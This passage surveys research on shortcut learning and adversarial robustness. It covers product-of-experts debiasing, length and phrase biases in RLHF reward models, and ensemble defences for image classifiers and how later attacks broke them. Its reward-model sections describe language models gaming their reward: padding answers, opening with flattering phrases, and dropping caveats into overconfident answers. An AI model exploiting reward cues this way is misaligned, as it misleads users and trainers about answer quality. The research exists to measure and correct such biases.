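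Clark and colleagues tested BERT, a pretrained language model, and a smaller recurrent network. For comparison, they also used "reweighting", which trains a model without an ensemble and weights each example by 1 minus the probability that the shortcut model assigns to the right class.

| Training | BERT, HANS | BERT, MNLI | Recurrent, HANS | Recurrent, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.40% | 84.24% | 50.58% | 78.73% |
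| Reweighting | 69.19% | 83.54% | 52.85% | 77.03% |
| Product of experts | 67.92% | 82.97% | 53.69% | 76.63% |
| Learned weight | 64.00% | 84.29% | 51.65% | 78.05% |
| Learned weight with penalty | 66.15% | 83.97% | 53.35% | 74.50% |

The product raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 5.5 points and lowered it on MNLI by 1.3. Simple reweighting did slightly better on both, though results varied considerably between runs.

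Clark and colleagues added an artificial shortcut to MNLI, a token in each example that indicated the right label 80% of the time in training and was random in testing. Ordinary training gave 69.4% test accuracy, while the product gave 76.3%, close to the 78.9% of a model trained with random tokens. When the token instead ruled out one of the three labels, reweighting reached only 70.4% because it gave nearly all training examples similar weights, while the product reached 77.3%.

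A third version broke the independence assumption by adding a second token that showed whether the first was informative. The product reached only 71.9% accuracy. When the second token marked the first as useless, the main model gave the label indicated by the first token an average probability of 22.5% instead of a third. It had learnt to cancel the shortcut model's misleading contribution, and it kept doing so after that model was removed. With a learned weight, accuracy was 75.8% and the average probability was 34.5%.

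The learned weight was also important on VQA-CP v2. The plain product barely changed accuracy, from 39.18% to 39.93%, but a learned weight raised it to 48.69%, and adding the penalty raised it to 52.05%. On the same dataset, opposing branches reached 41.17% for Ramakrishnan and colleagues and 42.33% for Grand and Belinkov. However, Clark and colleagues chose the penalty's strength on the test set, so the 52.05% is probably somewhat too high.

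*Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) independently proposed a similar method, in which the main model learns what a shortcut-only model fails to predict. *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) reports that the product of experts was by then widely used in language understanding, and combines several shortcut models instead of one.

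### From classifiers to reward models

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a network that scores its answers. People compare pairs of responses, and the reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score:

probability that A is preferred to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r is the score. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. If people slightly favour long answers, the reward model can learn length as a shortcut, and the language model may learn to pad its answers.

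Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, used the product of experts to keep a reward model from favouring long answers. Their main expert had 7 billion parameters. The second had 560 million, a higher learning rate and random noise in the numbers that represent its input words, which should make it learn length rather than meaning. They trained both together and discarded the second before reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, one language model's answers became 34% longer with an ordinary reward model and 14% longer with the product of experts. Human judges slightly preferred the answers from the product of experts (57.5%, counting ties as half a win).

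This method has a weakness, because nothing restricts the second expert to length. When Shen and colleagues enlarged it to 7.1 billion parameters, it ranked 66.7% of response pairs correctly, almost as many as the main expert's 67.5%. Always choosing the longer response would be right for about 58% of pairs in a version of the same dataset, so the large "length" expert had probably also learnt some of what makes a response good. The product then makes the main expert less likely to learn it.

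The 58% figure comes from *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025). Its second model receives only the length of the response and learns a curve that follows the reward as closely as possible, while the reward model learns to predict preferences and keep its scores uncorrelated with the curve. Training alternates between the two models every eight steps. The fitted curves rose steeply for short responses and flattened for longer ones, so subtracting a fixed amount per word would over-correct some responses and under-correct others.

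### Removing a named cue without a second model

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use a regulariser instead of a second model. They group responses by a cue, such as length, and penalise differences between the groups' reward distributions. In one test, the phrase "Yes, you are right." opened 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones. After reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model, the phrase appeared in all 50 sampled answers for 92.67% of test prompts. The penalty lowered this to 62.64%, or to 19.78% when they applied it separately to preferred and rejected responses.

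A simple calculation suggests why the separate comparison worked better. Suppose a perfect reward model gives every preferred response 1 and every rejected response 0. Responses with the phrase then average 0.8 and those without it 0.2, even though the model does not use the phrase to score them. The simple penalty would penalise this model, but the separate comparison would not. Any method that makes rewards uncorrelated with length has the same problem if longer answers really are better on average.

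Separate comparisons can also reduce accuracy. On film reviews in which positive sentiment was correlated with mentions of comedy, they lowered accuracy on reviews that mentioned comedy from 75.78% to 56.35%, whereas the simple penalty raised it to 89.45%.

A more recent method also uses gradient reversal but doesn't require anyone to name the cue. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits a reward model's internal representation into two parts. The reward depends only on the first part, which a further penalty compresses. An opposing branch predicts preferences from the second part, and reversed gradients remove from it whatever helps that prediction. A decoder has to reconstruct the original representation from both parts, so that training doesn't just discard information.

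They tested this with the phrase "Sure, here is the response:", which opened 80% of preferred and 20% of rejected training responses. When they added it at random to test responses, an ordinary reward model was 11.4 points less accurate than one trained without the phrase. For their method, CausalRM, the difference was 1.7 points.

It is less clear that gradient reversal is responsible. A spurious phrase that predicts preferences in training also helps the branch, so the reversed gradients should push the phrase out of the discarded part and perhaps into the part that determines the reward. The compression counteracts this. An earlier method that uses compression without an opposing branch lost only 4.0 points in the same test.

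### When correcting one bias strengthens another

All these methods target a cue in the reward model, but what matters is how the language model behaves after training with it. In May 2026, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, showed that correcting one bias can redirect the optimisation to another. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters using an existing reward model and a simple length penalty:

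new reward = old reward − λ · (number of tokens) / 100

As λ rose from 0 to 8, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or word fragments), as intended, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. But accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its confidence also became a worse guide to whether an answer was correct. Without the penalty (λ = 0), reinforcement learning left accuracy and confidence at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

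Lamparth and colleagues point out that penalising length discourages hedging, which reward models already tend to score poorly. At λ = 8, a 20-token caveat lowers the reward by 1.6 points, whether or not the answer needs the caveat.

Standard tests of reward models can miss this because they use a fixed collection of responses. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed on such a collection can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every response. They construct four cases with identical test data and reward models that differ only in the initial language model. The correction succeeds in one case, but in another it introduces a new bias without improving quality.

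They also retested a published correction that estimates and subtracts the effect of length. Across five reward models, it lowered the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled responses to all prompts. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the four most advanced reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction.

None of the 30 published works in their survey reported enough evidence to rule out such a substitution. They recommend testing the language model's own outputs after optimisation, using at least two starting models, and measuring length, confidence and flattery together. Even then, an unmeasured bias could grow. An ensemble of reward models is another approach, but its members may share the same bias.

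### What each method needs to know

Adversarial training on perturbed inputs does not require a list of shortcuts, because the attack finds any feature that a small change can reverse. But a small perturbation does not turn "What sport" into a different question or shorten an answer by half. Methods that use a second model or a named cue can handle such large changes, but they need more information in advance.

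| Method | What people have to supply |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | A norm and a perturbation budget |
| Opposing branch for questions | A part of the input that contains the shortcut |
| Product of experts | A model that can use little besides the shortcut |
| Penalties on length or a phrase | A measurement of the cue in every response |
| CausalRM | No named cue |

The product of experts also needs training examples on which the shortcut fails. If the shortcut model always gives the right class a probability of 1, the joint loss is zero and the main model learns nothing. Adversarial training would still teach the network to classify these examples, though the network might use the shortcut to do so.

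Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, showed that genuine features can in theory be separated from spurious ones in two cases. In the first, a measurable stand-in for the spurious features, such as response length, affects them strongly enough. In the second, several people label the data. Separation is then possible, under some further assumptions including that rewards are linear in the underlying features, if every labeller relies on all the genuine features and no spurious feature influences every labeller. If every labeller prefers longer answers, for example, their choices alone can't show that length is not part of quality.

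## Ensembles whose members are trained to have different weaknesses

Suppose three classifiers vote on the label of a picture, and an attack fools each of them with probability 0.4. If their failures are independent, the attack fools at least two with probability 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³, or about 0.35. If they always fail on the same pictures, the probability stays at 0.4.

Independence helps more when each member is hard to fool. If each member is fooled with probability 0.05, voting lowers the risk to 0.007. If that probability is above one half, voting raises the risk, for example from 0.6 to 0.65. A direct attack on an ordinary network almost always succeeds, so an ensemble would be vulnerable to an attacker who could fool every member that often, even if its members failed independently.

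The failures are not independent in practice either, probably because networks trained on the same images share non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues argue. In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained ordinary ensembles of small ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with 50 steps of PGD. At an l-infinity budget of 0.01 of the pixel range (about 2.6/255), an ensemble of three had 1.1% accuracy and an ensemble of eight had 2.8%. At 0.02, both had 0% accuracy.

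Several training methods therefore try to give the members different weaknesses. Their success depends heavily on whether the attacker can see the ensemble's weights.

### Why different weaknesses may not be enough

The calculation for independent failures assumes that the attacker picks a perturbation without considering how the members differ. An attacker who has the weights can instead use the gradient of the ensemble's averaged output to look for one perturbation that fools several members at once.

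Three linear members might have input gradients whose entries are +0.01 or −0.01, with unrelated signs. In a picture with thousands of input values, these gradients are almost at right angles. All three signs agree at a quarter of the input values, where the averaged gradient has a size of 0.01. At the rest, one sign differs from the other two and the size is 0.0033. The mean size is 0.005, so an l-infinity attack on the average does half as much damage as an attack on one member. With eight such members, it still does 27% as much.

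Ensemble members that use entirely separate pixels also have gradients at right angles, but this gives them no added robustness against an attacker who can change every pixel by the full l-infinity budget at once.

Shrinking gradients can achieve much more than making the ensemble members' gradients point in different directions. The gradient penalty of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues made one network's gradients about 90 times smaller in length on clean images.

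### Different second choices

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, proposed adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), which makes the members disagree about the wrong labels. For each member, they delete the true label from the list of predicted probabilities and scale the remaining list to length one. These lists form the columns of a matrix M, and the diversity of the ensemble is

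ED = det( Mᵀ · M )

Diversity is the squared volume that the lists span. It is 1 if the lists are all at right angles and 0 if two members have identical lists. For two members, it equals 1 minus the squared cosine between their lists. If one member gives a frog picture probabilities of 0.2 for "cat" and 0.1 for "ship", and the other gives 0.1 and 0.2, the cosine is 0.8 and the diversity is 0.36.

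Training minimises

sum of the members' losses − α · H(average prediction) − β · log ED

H is the entropy, which is higher when the ensemble is less certain. Pang and colleagues proved that without the entropy term, the diversity term has no effect on the ideal solution, because every member would give the true label a probability of 1 and have nothing left to distribute among the wrong labels. With both terms, if there are three members and ten classes, each member ideally divides its leftover probability among three wrong labels that no other member uses. The hope is that a perturbation will push the members towards different labels.

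On CIFAR-10, Pang and colleagues reported that ADP raised the accuracy of three ResNet-20s under PGD attack from 23.4% to 48.4% at a perturbation budget of 0.01, and from 6.6% to 30.4% at 0.02. Training took about 10% longer, and clean accuracy rose slightly. However, the entropy term alone gave 43.2% and 26.8%, so most of the gain did not need the diversity term.

Tramèr and colleagues found several reasons to distrust these results. The PGD attacks ran for only ten steps, probably too few to find the strongest perturbations. The ensemble also appeared to rival adversarially trained models, which would be surprising for a method that doesn't train on attacks. PGD also did less damage than a nearly identical attack that starts from the original picture instead of a random point nearby. They suspected that either more steps or a substantially different attack would lower the accuracy.

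Later tests confirmed that longer attacks are enough to defeat ADP. Yang and colleagues attacked an ADP ensemble of three networks using 50 steps and five random starts, and measured 9.3% accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.01 and 0.4% at 0.02. *TRS* (2021), which proposes a competing method, reports 9.0% and 0.1%.

ADP ensembles are also vulnerable to attacks made on other models. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out that if ADP prevented transfer, attacks made on a substitute model should fail. Yang and colleagues made such attacks on ordinary ensembles and transferred them to ADP ensembles, whose accuracy fell to zero at a perturbation budget of 0.03. For one ensemble of eight, at a budget of 0.02, accuracy was 0.4% under the transferred attacks and 4.9% under the direct attack. Athalye and colleagues list transferred attacks being stronger than direct ones as a warning sign of gradient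 masking.

ADP only constrains what the members predict on clean pictures. Two members can have different second choices for a frog and still rely on the same fragile pattern to recognise it. Between 60% and 70% of the attacks that fooled one ADP member also fooled another.

Tramèr and colleagues also broke an ensemble by Verma and Swami that gets its diversity by training each member to separate a different random set of classes from the rest. The pattern of the members' outputs identifies the class. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 57% at an attack budget of 0.031 and nearly 40% at 0.5. The second figure can't reflect real robustness, because a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every picture uniformly grey. The ensemble looked robust because a numerically unstable chain of operations spoiled the gradients. Tramèr and colleagues bypassed these operations and used a different attack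 loss, which brought accuracy at 0.031 below 20%. They brought it below 5% by targeting each wrong label in turn, with several restarts.

### Gradients that point in different directions

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, act on the input gradients directly. If the loss gradients of two members point the same way, a perturbation that raises one loss also raises the other. Their gradient alignment loss (GAL) penalises this for every pair of members a and b:

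GAL = log( sum over all pairs of exp( cos( g_a, g_b ) ) )

Here g_a is member a's loss gradient with respect to the picture. Training adds 0.5 · GAL to the average of the members' ordinary losses. The exponential gives more weight to the most similar pair, smoothly approximating a penalty on only the largest cosine. The networks need leaky ReLU, which passes on a small part of negative inputs. With the usual ReLU, so many gradient entries are zero that the penalty provides little training signal.

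Kariyappa and Qureshi tested GAL only against attackers who cannot see the weights and must transfer attacks from their own ensemble. In tests by Yang and colleagues, a GAL ensemble of three kept 39.8% accuracy under transferred attacks at a budget of 0.03, while ordinary and ADP ensembles kept none. But under direct attack, its accuracy was 9.3% at a budget of 0.01 and 0.3% at 0.02, no better than ADP's.

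The members had not become very different, either. More than 80% of attacks transferred between two of the three. This may be partly because GAL penalises a single similar pair only weakly. A pair with a cosine of 0.8 gets only about twice the weight of a pair with a cosine of 0.1.

Bogun, Kostadinov and Borth (2022), in *Saliency Diversified Deep Ensemble for Robustness to Adversaries*, apply the same formula to saliency maps, so that members become sensitive to different parts of the picture. Their map s_m is the gradient of member m's output for the true label y:

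s_m = ∂f_m(x)[y] / ∂x

If the output is a probability p and the loss is −log p, the loss gradient is the saliency map divided by −p. Rescaling the two maps and flipping both their signs does not change the cosine between them, so the penalty is identical to GAL. The two penalties differ only if the map uses the raw score before it is converted to a probability.

On handwritten digits, saliency-map diversity raised accuracy under ten-step PGD from 2.9% to 21.4% at a budget of 0.3, and combining it with DVERGE raised accuracy to 54.7%. On CIFAR-10 at the same budget, which is about ten times the usual one, accuracy went from 1.0% to 2.3% with saliency-map diversity and to 1.2% with the combination. Guessing would give 10%, so the CIFAR-10 results show no useful robustness. Bogun and colleagues note that the results for saliency-map diversity alone also varied a lot between runs.

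The penalty can also lead members to use spurious features. If one member relies on a gull's bill and another on its wing, a third can lower the penalty by relying on the lake in the background.

### Adding smoothness

GAL makes the gradients differ at the training pictures, but they may line up again a short distance away. *TRS* therefore adds a second condition, smoothness, and proves a limit on transfer that depends on both. Take an attack that successfully pushes member F to a chosen wrong label, within an l2 budget ε. The probability that the same perturbation pushes member G to that label too is at most

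(ξ_F + ξ_G) / ( ℓ − ε · B · (1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − β · ε² )

The ξ terms are the members' average losses on clean pictures, and ℓ is the lowest loss that either member has for the attacker's label on any clean picture. B is the greatest length of any gradient, S is the highest cosine between the two members' gradients, and β limits how quickly the gradients can change between points. The bound holds only if the denominator is positive.

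To illustrate how much each quantity matters, suppose each average loss is 0.1, ℓ = 4, ε · B = 1 and β · ε² = 0.2. With identical gradients (S = 1), the bound is 0.2/1.8, or 11.1%. With gradients at right angles (S = 0), it is 9.6%. With identical gradients of half the length, it is 7.1%, which is also the lowest bound possible at the original length, reached when the gradients are exactly opposite (S = −1). In networks with large gradients, the denominator is negative and the bound does not apply.

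The regulariser for each pair of members is

λ_a · |cos( g_F, g_G )| + λ_b · max over nearby x̂ of ( ‖g_F(x̂)‖ + ‖g_G(x̂)‖ )

Because of the absolute value, the first term is lowest when the members' gradients are at right angles. GAL instead rewards exactly opposite gradients, which according to *TRS* makes members contradict rather than complement each other. Opposite gradients of equal length also cancel in the average loss, so PGD on that loss would have no direction to start in, although each member might be as easy to fool as before. The second term in *TRS* penalises the gradient at the worst point in the neighbourhood, found by a six-step search, which addresses the weakness of penalising gradients only on clean pictures.

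The experiments used three ResNet-20s, with 50-step PGD on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Accuracy at 0.01 | Accuracy at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| GAL | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| DVERGE | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| Different gradients only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Different gradients and a penalty at the clean picture | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| TRS | 50.5% | 15.1% |

At a budget of 0.02, the smoothness term without the similarity term gave 13.8%, so it accounts for nearly all of the 15.1% reached with both, and different gradients alone achieve nothing. Handwritten digits showed the same pattern at a budget of 0.15, with 0.0% for different gradients alone, 80.7% for smoothness alone and 85.1% for both. *TRS* concludes, more mildly, that both terms matter and that smoothness contributes the most.

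These figures seem reliable for the attacks tested. Two of AutoAttack's versions of PGD gave almost the same accuracy, and raising the number of PGD steps to 1,000 lowered it only slightly. But clean accuracy was 86.7%, about 5 points lower than with DVERGE, and each pass over the training data took 3.7 times as long.

### Spreading fragile features across the members

DVERGE, the method of Yang and colleagues, works on the non-robust features themselves. It finds patterns that fool one member and trains the others to ignore them. Take a training picture x of a frog and another picture x_s of a ship, with the label y_s. After some ordinary training, the method repeats the following steps:

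1. Choose a layer of the networks at random. This choice stays fixed for one pass over the data.
2. For each member j, alter the ship picture slightly until member j's chosen layer responds to it much as it responds to the frog.
3. Train every other member i to label the altered picture "ship".

In the second step, the altered picture x′_j is the picture z that minimises

‖f_j(z) − f_j(x)‖², with no entry of z − x_s larger than ε

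where f_j is the output of member j's chosen layer. This closely resembles the way Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt pictures from a robust network's features, but with a limit on the change and with networks that are not robust. To a person, x′_j still shows a ship. Whatever makes member j respond as if to a frog is therefore a pattern that a small change can plant in a picture. The third step is then

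minimise over member i: sum over all j ≠ i of L_i( x′_j, y_s )

Yang and colleagues first considered rewarding member i for a high loss on the label "frog", but that loss has no upper limit, so training could diverge. Training the member to predict "ship" instead sets an achievable goal.

DVERGE resembles adversarial training, but the perturbations target other members, so a member can keep a non-robust feature as long as the others do not use it. Suppose that faint barring, a slight colour cast and a fine edge pattern all help to identify water birds. Adversarial training discourages every member from using any of them, while DVERGE allows each member to keep a different one. The ensemble benefits from all three on clean pictures, but an attacker who knows the weights need only reverse two of them at once.

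The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.03, or about 8/255. For the transferred attacks, Yang and colleagues used ordinary ensembles to make 30 adversarial versions of each picture. They counted a picture as correct only if the ensemble being tested classified all 30 correctly. The direct attack was 50-step PGD with five random starts.

| Training | Clean, 3 members | Transferred, 3 members | Direct, 3 members | Clean, 8 members | Transferred, 8 members | Direct, 8 members |
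|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0% | 0% | 94.4% | 0% | 0% |
| ADP | 92.8% | 0% | 0% | 93.4% | 0% | 2.5% |
| GAL | 88.3% | 39.8% | 0% | 92.4% | 21.7% | 0.9% |
| DVERGE | 91.3% | 51.0% | 2.2% | 91.1% | 65.0% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial | 77.2% | 73.2% | 48.2% | 79.4% | 74.9% | 48.9% |
| DVERGE and adversarial | 81.4% | 75.3% | 44.1% | 85.0% | 76.8% | 40.8% |

DVERGE works as designed. It keeps clean accuracy high, resists transferred attacks much better than ADP or GAL, and improves as the ensemble grows. In the ensemble of three, only 3% to 6% of the attacks that fooled one member also fooled another.

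Yet accuracy under direct attack was only 2.2%. If the attacker could only attack one member and hope for transfer, with a 5% chance for each of the others, a majority vote would fail about 10% of the time, leaving the ensemble about 90% accurate. The transfer rate between members is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy when all of them are attacked together.

The protection against outsiders also depends on what they know. When attackers trained their own DVERGE ensemble and transferred attacks from it, accuracy fell from 51.0% to 23.8% for three members and from 65.0% to 32.0% for eight. The method and its code are public, so the lower figures better indicate how the defence would hold up against a determined attacker.

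Some of DVERGE's robustness probably has little to do with diversity. Yang and colleagues tried using one fixed layer instead of a random one. Layers close to the output gave the least transfer between members, but layers close to the input made each member more robust on its own, which mattered more. With the output layer, the ensemble had 37.3% accuracy under transferred attacks at 0.03 and 33.5% under direct attacks at 0.01. With an early layer, the figures were 50.7% and 39.3%. Training on perturbed images with their correct labels seems to give the members some of the benefit of adversarial training, even though the perturbations target other networks.

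Members of larger ensembles can also end up sharing weaknesses. With five members and a training budget of 0.07, 79% of the attacks on one member also fooled a second member, and 48% of the attacks on the second fooled the first. Yang and colleagues could not explain this and used a budget of 0.05 for ensembles of that size.

DVERGE takes almost as much computation as adversarial training. Training three members on one graphics card took 10.5 hours, compared with 11.5 for adversarial training and one for ordinary training. Its perturbations, though larger than usual, cannot hide a lake in an image if all the members rely on it.

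### Ensemble adversarial training

Ensemble adversarial training, which Tramèr, Kurakin and others introduced in 2017, can produce a single network despite its name. It adds adversarial examples from other, already trained networks to the training pictures. Those other networks stay fixed, so the network being trained cannot weaken the attacks by masking its own gradients. In DVERGE, the members that supply the perturbations also keep changing during training.

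Kariyappa and Qureshi used the method to train ensembles of five ResNet-20s, with one-step attacks on a fixed network, and compared it with GAL. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the most successful of five transferred attacks.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Budget 0.03 | Budget 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.9% | 8.6% | 3.2% |
| GAL | 84.0% | 50.0% | 11.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial | 87.9% | 65.9% | 30.5% |
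| Both | 84.7% | 71.3% | 46.3% |

Ensemble adversarial training alone beat GAL on all three measures. Adding GAL improved its performance against transferred attacks but lowered clean accuracy by about 3 points. Kariyappa and Qureshi did not test direct attacks. According to Bogun and colleagues, ensemble adversarial training performs poorly against such attacks.

### What theory says about combining robust members

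Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, proved that under certain conditions two networks make fewer mistakes than one on pairs of similar pictures with different labels. Adversarial training makes such pairs harder to separate because it flattens the loss around each picture.

Its main assumption is that when two pictures look alike, a network often labels one correctly with high confidence and wrongly gives the other the same label with lower confidence. Suppose the pictures show a cat and a dog. The first network gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 for the cat picture and 0.6 for the dog picture. The second gives "dog" a probability of 0.8 for the dog picture and 0.6 for the cat picture. Each network gets one picture wrong, but averaging their probabilities gives the correct label 0.6 for both pictures.

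The precise assumption is that this happens with a probability of at least 42.5% for each picture of a pair. The networks must also have limited curvature and sensitivity, and spread their remaining probability thinly over the other labels. An ensemble of two networks then has a lower expected error on ambiguous pairs than a single network, whether it averages their outputs or takes the larger output for each label.

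The theorem helps explain clean accuracy, but it offers little assurance against attack, because the pairs come from the dataset and no attacker searches for a perturbation that defeats the average. The comparison is also with one network from the same family, not with a single network that has as many weights as the two together.

Deng and Mu also propose iGAT, a training method that accounts for attacks on the whole ensemble. It generates adversarial examples against the combined output, distributes the hardest ones among the members, and adds a regulariser that corrects the worst weaknesses of individual members. They applied iGAT to four existing ensemble defences and report improvements of up to 17% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

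### Diversity on top of adversarial training

An ensemble of adversarially trained networks gains little from extra members. In tests by Yang and colleagues, going from three members to eight raised accuracy under direct attack at 0.03 from 48.2% to 48.9%. Adding DVERGE to make the members more diverse lowered accuracy to 44.1% with three members and 40.8% with eight. Yang and colleagues attribute this drop to limited capacity, because a network that learns more of the varied fragile features has less room for robust ones.

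At a budget of 0.01, the combination raised the accuracy of eight members under direct attack from 70.9% to 72.3%, while clean accuracy rose more, from 79.4% to 85.0%. Of the pictures that the ensemble classified correctly without an attack, the share it still classified correctly under attack fell from 89% to 85%. For transferred attacks at 0.03, this share also fell, from 94% to 90%. The gain from diversity here is in clean accuracy, as one would expect from members that keep more non-robust features.

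Other combinations give slightly more favourable results. In *TRS*, adding the regulariser to adversarial training raised the share of correctly classified CIFAR-10 pictures that survive 50-step PGD from 88.4% to 90.7% at a budget of 0.01, and from 76.1% to 76.6% at 0.02. Under a one-step attack at 0.04, adding it lowered the share from 60.0% to 58.0%. Since the regulariser includes a strong smoothness penalty, the small gains may not come from diversity. For ADP, Pang and colleagues reported an increase from 32.8% to 36.2% at 0.02, but they used the same ten-step attack that had greatly overstated the robustness of ADP alone.

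On this evidence, diversity among adversarially trained members adds little or no robustness against an attacker who knows the weights. The RobustBench ranking of April 2026 is consistent with this, as both ensembles in its top ten are less robust than the best single network.

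## Combining image resolutions and network layers in one ensemble

An ensemble doesn't need separately trained networks. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) built one inside a single network, using several versions of the picture and several of the network's layers. They hoped that a network whose vision was closer to a person's would be robust without adversarial training. In the essay *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby version of general AI alignment* (2024), Fort argues that adversarial training cannot keep up with the number of possible pictures because it removes mistakes one by one. He estimates that the new defence needs 100 to 1,000 times less computation.

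### Resolutions, layers and CrossMax

The network receives each CIFAR picture at four resolutions (32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across). The smaller copies are enlarged to 32 pixels and stacked with the original, giving 12 colour channels instead of 3. Each copy gets random noise, a random shift of up to 3 pixels, and small random changes in contrast and colour, loosely imitating the movements of the human eye. Shrinking the picture mostly removes fine patterns. For example, if an attacker raises and lowers neighbouring pixels by 8/255 in a chessboard pattern, averaging each block of four pixels cancels the change.

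The second part of the defence adds a simple linear classifier to each layer. In a ResNet-152, attacks of size 8/255 on the final output hardly affected the classifiers on most earlier layers, which still recognised a dog in an image that the final layer labelled a car. Attacks on early or middle layers also mainly affected the classifiers on nearby layers. But each of these attacks targeted only one layer. Members of DVERGE ensembles also rarely shared mistakes, yet attacks on all of them at once still succeeded.

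The third part, CrossMax, is a rule for combining the layers' scores so that one badly fooled layer cannot dominate:

1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score.
2. From each class's results, subtract the highest result that any layer gives that class.
3. For each class, take the median over the layers, and choose the class with the highest median.

The median suits predictors of equal quality. Early layers are less accurate than late ones, so Fort and Lakshminarayanan usually take the third-highest value instead when combining layers. The example below uses the median for simplicity. An attacker has made layer C classify a frog as a horse, and each cell lists the scores for frog, horse and ship.

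| | Original scores | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 4, 2, 1 | 0, −2, −3 | 0, −2, 0 |
| Layer B | 5, 3, 1 | 0, −2, −4 | 0, −2, −1 |
| Layer C | 0, 12, 1 | −12, 0, −11 | −12, 0, −8 |

The original scores average 3 for frog and 5.7 for horse, so ordinary averaging gives the wrong answer. The medians after step 2 are 0 for frog, −2 for horse and −1 for ship, so CrossMax correctly picks frog.

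A plain median would also have worked here, but it did little against real attacks. For ten ordinary ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 at an attack budget of 4/255, robust accuracy was 22% with both subtractions and 4% with neither. Using only one subtraction, or reversing their order, gave 4% or less.

Some of that gain may be gradient masking, because the second subtraction can hide an attacker's progress. Suppose layer C has not been fooled and gives scores of 4, 3 and 1, so the combined score for horse is −1. If the attacker raises the horse score by 0.5 in every layer, all three layers move closer to a mistake, but the combined score stays at −1 because the amount subtracted in step 2 also rises. If the attacker raises it only in layer C, the combined score for horse falls to −1.5. An attack that follows the gradient of this output would avoid that change, even though it brings layer C closer to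 being fooled.

### The original results

Fort and Lakshminarayanan fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-152s on the CIFAR datasets and tested them at 8/255 with the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences, which runs two versions of PGD in turn. The table gives both the robust accuracy they reported as their result and the lower figure they listed after the second attack.

| Model | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, reported | CIFAR-10, after second attack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, reported | CIFAR-100, after second attack |
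|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolutions only | 89.17% | 41.44% | 21.88% | 65.70% | 25.00% | 13.28% |
| Resolutions and layers | 87.14% | 53.12% | 43.75% | 65.71% | 46.29% | 30.08% |
| Three such ensembles combined | 90.20% | 71.88% | 68.75% | 67.71% | 48.16% | 37.32% |
| The same with one-step adversarial training | 87.00% | 78.13% | 72.65% | 61.17% | 51.28% | 43.04% |

The best RobustBench entries at the time scored 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100. By the reported figures, the defence beat the CIFAR-100 record without adversarial training and beat both records with a little. But those figures appear to come from running the attacked images through the network again with fresh random noise. By the lower figures, the defence beat neither record without adversarial training. With it, the defence remained below the CIFAR-10 record and beat the CIFAR-100 record by less than half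 a point. The CIFAR-10 tests also used only 128 images, so their sampling error is about 4 points.

To check for gradient masking, Fort and Lakshminarayanan replaced the last step of CrossMax with a plain average in an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network. Robust accuracy fell from 57.81% to 39.06%, and they argued that masking would have caused a larger drop. But the check left the random noise in place, and noise can also mask gradients.

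### The re-evaluation

Several months later, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2024) found that the defence's randomness and its method of combining predictions both masked the gradients. The loss jumped up and down with slight changes to the picture, so the gradient at one point was a poor guide to the effect of a longer step. The paper also reported a unit test, which checks whether an attack can find adversarial examples that are known to exist. A reliable attack should pass nearly every time, but the pass rate on this defence was only 60%.

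Standard adaptive techniques then reduced robust accuracy at 8/255 from 61.8% to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.9% to 13.6% on CIFAR-100. With only 100 test images, the lower figures could be off by 6 or 7 points, which is small compared with the drops.

These are the corrected figures, from February 2025. The first version of the re-evaluation, from November 2024, reported almost no remaining robustness because of a bug, which Fort (2025) describes in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and in each round it measured the 8/255 limit from the previous round's result instead of from the original picture. The total change was therefore about 16/255 after two rounds and 31/255 after four, and could reach 160/255. Zhang and Tramèr, two of the critics, acknowledged the mistake in December 2024.

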